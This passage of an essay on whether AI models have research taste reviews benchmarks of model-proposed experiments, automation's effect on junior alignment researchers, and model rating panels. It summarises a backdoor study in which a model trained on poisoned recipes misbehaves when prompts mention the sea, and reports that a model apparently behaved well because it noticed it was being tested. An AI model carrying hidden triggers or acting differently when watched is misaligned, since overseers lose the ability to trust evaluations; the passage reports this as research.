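Most of the experiments extended the original paper, and only 5% opened a new direction. When models listed follow-ups from the paper alone, their lists included 44% of the proposed experiments. Human researchers might also mostly propose obvious next steps, but Kanke had no human participants for comparison. AI models also supplied all the ratings, so the study could not detect a mistake that every model shares.

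### Predicting what researchers will do

*IdeaTaste* compares models' proposals with the papers that researchers went on to publish. Six models wrote more than 90,000 proposals in four areas of computer science. Human papers from 2026 seldom match one another closely, so the benchmark uses their level of similarity as the baseline for scoring the models. The models reached about 26% of that human level for the literature they cited and 18% for their ideas.

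Resemblance to human ideas was a poor guide to which model had the best ideas. Llama 4 Scout, the oldest model, matched the most human ideas, but expert reviewers who did not know the source gave its proposals an average of 22.5 out of 100. DeepSeek-V4-Flash matched far fewer but averaged 46.9, close to the human papers' 49.5. These averages come from only 16 proposals per model. Proposals without a human counterpart seemed less likely to succeed, but their overall ratings were almost the same (37.9, against 39.2 for proposals with one).

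Roytburg and Shi (2026) applied the same idea to alignment in *Can Frontier Models Autocomplete Safety Research?* They took four safety papers, hid every experiment except the main one, and asked seven models to guess the rest, with up to 64 proposals per attempt. Together, the models found all eight hidden findings of one paper but only two of seven for another. The newer and more capable Claude Fable 5 did no better than Sonnet 4.6 on any paper.

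In the hardest paper, researchers trained a model on harmless recipes mixed with recipes for poisonous fish. It behaved well in ordinary tests but badly when a prompt mentioned the sea. The researchers then showed that a safety technique called inoculation prompting can leave a similar hidden problem. Developers using it train a model on bad behaviour while telling it to behave badly, hoping it will behave well without that instruction. No model made this connection from the main experiment alone.

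The models did have other sensible ideas. One was to give the trained model to testers who had not seen its training data and see whether they could find the trigger. A safety team might learn more from that experiment than from some of those in the paper. Roytburg and Shi call the models' alternatives valid, but their test gives no credit for them.

### Why the tests disagree

The three kinds of test could reward different choices in research on sparse autoencoders. In a hypothetical case from 2023, a model has to choose between making autoencoders reproduce a neural network's activity more accurately and checking whether they detect harmful requests better than a linear probe.

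A citation test would probably have favoured improving the autoencoders, because everyone building them would cite the work. A resemblance test would have favoured it too, since many researchers did that. An outcome test would have compared the detectors and rewarded the model for choosing the linear probe. The field most needed to know which detector worked better, but the test would not have measured whether the model would have proposed the comparison itself.

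Outcome tests are closest to what alignment needs, because an experiment can contradict what a whole community believes. A model trained to predict citations or imitate researchers gets no reward for noticing that everyone is wrong. If the field had spent two years on a mistaken direction, such a model would learn to recommend more work on it.

But an outcome test is only as good as the outcome it measures. Bowkis and colleagues consider training a model to predict the results of existing honesty tests, in the hope that it will learn to design experiments that reveal whether a model is honest. They point out that this training can be no better than the honesty tests. If a model behaves well because it notices it is being tested, as Claude Sonnet 4.5 apparently did, the model trained to predict results could get every one right and learn little about honesty.

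Bowkis and colleagues suggest studying such hard judgements with completed research that is too recent for a model to have seen. To test strategic taste, a researcher could give a model only the literature up to 2022 and ask which of ten interpretability methods would still seem useful three years later. That would be closer to the choice a new researcher faces. However, few research directions in the field have been clearly judged useful or not, and those judgements would still be human opinion rather than a measurement of reduced risk.

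### Cheaper experiments and lost apprenticeships

Even if models never become good judges of problems, they can help researchers learn faster by running experiments. In Kanke's study, it cost about $15 to propose five small experiments, run them and rerun them on a second machine. The typical experiment took 12 minutes to implement. At that price, a beginner could predict the results of 100 experiments and have the predictions scored for about $300. The prediction log described earlier would fill up in days instead of ten weeks.

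Larger projects may speed up too. In *I underestimated safety research speedups from safe AI*, a safety researcher estimates that an interpretability project had recently become 1.5 to 2 times as fast, and that better tools could make it 3 to 5 times as fast as a year earlier, even without better models. Someone who used to finish two projects a year might then finish six or more. They would learn more often whether a method worked, but they would not find out any sooner whether it made future AI systems safer.

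Fast feedback can also be wrong. In Kanke's study, AI auditors judged that 18% of the experiments one model ran were unsound, compared with 3% for another. A beginner who used the first model without reading its code might draw a false lesson from nearly one experiment in five.

Students can also pick up bad habits from models. Jaffe and Sherburn noticed that the strongest human experts began by measuring how much their scores varied by chance, and later ignored any single improvement smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check whether a result was due to chance. A student who learned by watching it could learn to run experiments quickly but trust the results too easily.

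Automation may do more harm by removing the work that beginners used to learn from. Junior researchers traditionally ran experiments others had chosen, and saw many results before choosing their own projects. MATS favoured Iterators partly because it expected experienced ones to grow into research leaders. If an agent can do an Iterator's work for a thirtieth of the price, employers have less reason to pay a beginner to do it.

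AI companies seem to have automated experiments sooner than the choice of what to study. Kanke cites an assessment by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, of work inside four leading companies in early 2026. METR saw no sign that these companies let agents decide what to research or how to spend money. Employers in alignment expect taste to matter more as routine work disappears. They could therefore want experienced judgement while hiring fewer people into the jobs where researchers used to develop it.

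We lack direct evidence that this is already harming junior researchers. Nobody appears to have followed two similar groups of beginners, one that ran its own experiments and one that delegated them to AI, to see which later chose better problems. *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) argues that AI also weakens human judgement by drawing researchers towards problems with plenty of data and a metric to optimise. This is plausible for alignment, where autoencoder researchers were drawn to such metrics even without AI agents.

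A programme can keep some of the benefit of junior work by letting agents write the code and leaving the decisions to the fellow. Before each experiment, the fellow would predict the result and say what would change their mind. Afterwards, they would explain the result before reading the agent's explanation. Repeating a few experiments by hand would show them how often the agent is wrong.

### Models as extra judges and practice partners

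A selection panel could use models now, provided it did not treat several models as independent judges. Suppose every rating, from a person or a model, has a correlation of 0.3 with an idea's true value. Suppose also that people's errors are unrelated to one another and to the models' errors, but that the models share half of their error variance. The table shows how well different panels would do.

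| Panel | Correlation with the idea's true value |
|---|---|
| Three people | 0.48 |
| Three people and six models, all counted equally | 0.50 |
| Three people and 20 models, all counted equally | 0.44 |
| Three people, plus the average of six models counted as one rater | 0.55 |

Adding 20 models to the panel, each with the same weight as a person, makes it worse than having no models at all, because the models share mistakes and together outvote the people. Counting the models' average as a single opinion gives most of the available benefit. These numbers are invented, and a programme should first check whether a model's ratings predict any outcome the programme cares about.

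There is some evidence that models share errors. Kanke found that models from the same company agreed more about which experiments to run. Averaging six models' forecasts of the results beat the typical model but only equalled the best one. In *Eliciting Research Taste in LLMs through Future Research Direction Choice* (2026), eight models chose the next direction for a piece of research. When they departed from the direction its authors recommended, they tended to do so in the same ways. The models may have noticed something the authors missed, or they may all have learned the same bias.

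Models may still correct some human biases. The researchers in TASTE tended to prefer novel proposals, while the models in Kanke's study ranked obvious follow-ups higher. A panel that looked at human and model ratings separately could ask why they differed before deciding. Missed earlier work and misread passages together caused about a quarter of the disagreements in TASTE, and models could help by searching for earlier work and pointing out passages that a judge has misread.

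Models could be given the same practice exercise as fellows, in which a fellow reads only the start of a paper, designs an experiment and compares it with the published one. If several models all propose the fellow's idea, the idea is probably obvious, which is useful to know even when it is good.

As another exercise, a mentor could rate five AI-generated extensions of their own paper, and fellows could try to predict the ratings, as Nanda recommends. In *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (2026), researchers took about 15 minutes to review five such extensions of their own preprints. The mentor knows which of these ideas the team already tried and dropped, information a model can't get from the published paper.

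The main risk is that researchers who practise with the same model will start to think alike. Tang and Yang (2026), in *AI Research Agents Narrow Scientific Exploration*, generated 219,655 ideas with five models and five agent designs. The ideas were more concentrated than human papers in the same areas and stayed closer to the literature they started from. *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (2026) also found that models' ideas cluster around fewer patterns than human papers do.

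If researchers all use the same model, the effect is similar to having one mentor train the whole field. Suppose the model caused the errors of 100 otherwise independent researchers to have a correlation of 0.1. By the formula used earlier for mentors, their combined opinion would be worth about as much as that of nine independent researchers. Recruiting mentors with different views would not help much if all their students took their ideas to the same model first.

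Fellows can reduce this risk by writing down their own ideas before they consult a model. *Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It* (2026) also recommends that a named researcher take responsibility for every question a project pursues and explain why they chose it. The paper's reason is that outsiders can't tell whether a person really chose a question that an AI had ranked first.

A programme could measure the narrowing in a single cohort. It could ask a random half of its fellows to list ten possible projects before using a model, and let the other half use one from the start. Judges who did not know which group was which could then count the different problems in each group's lists.
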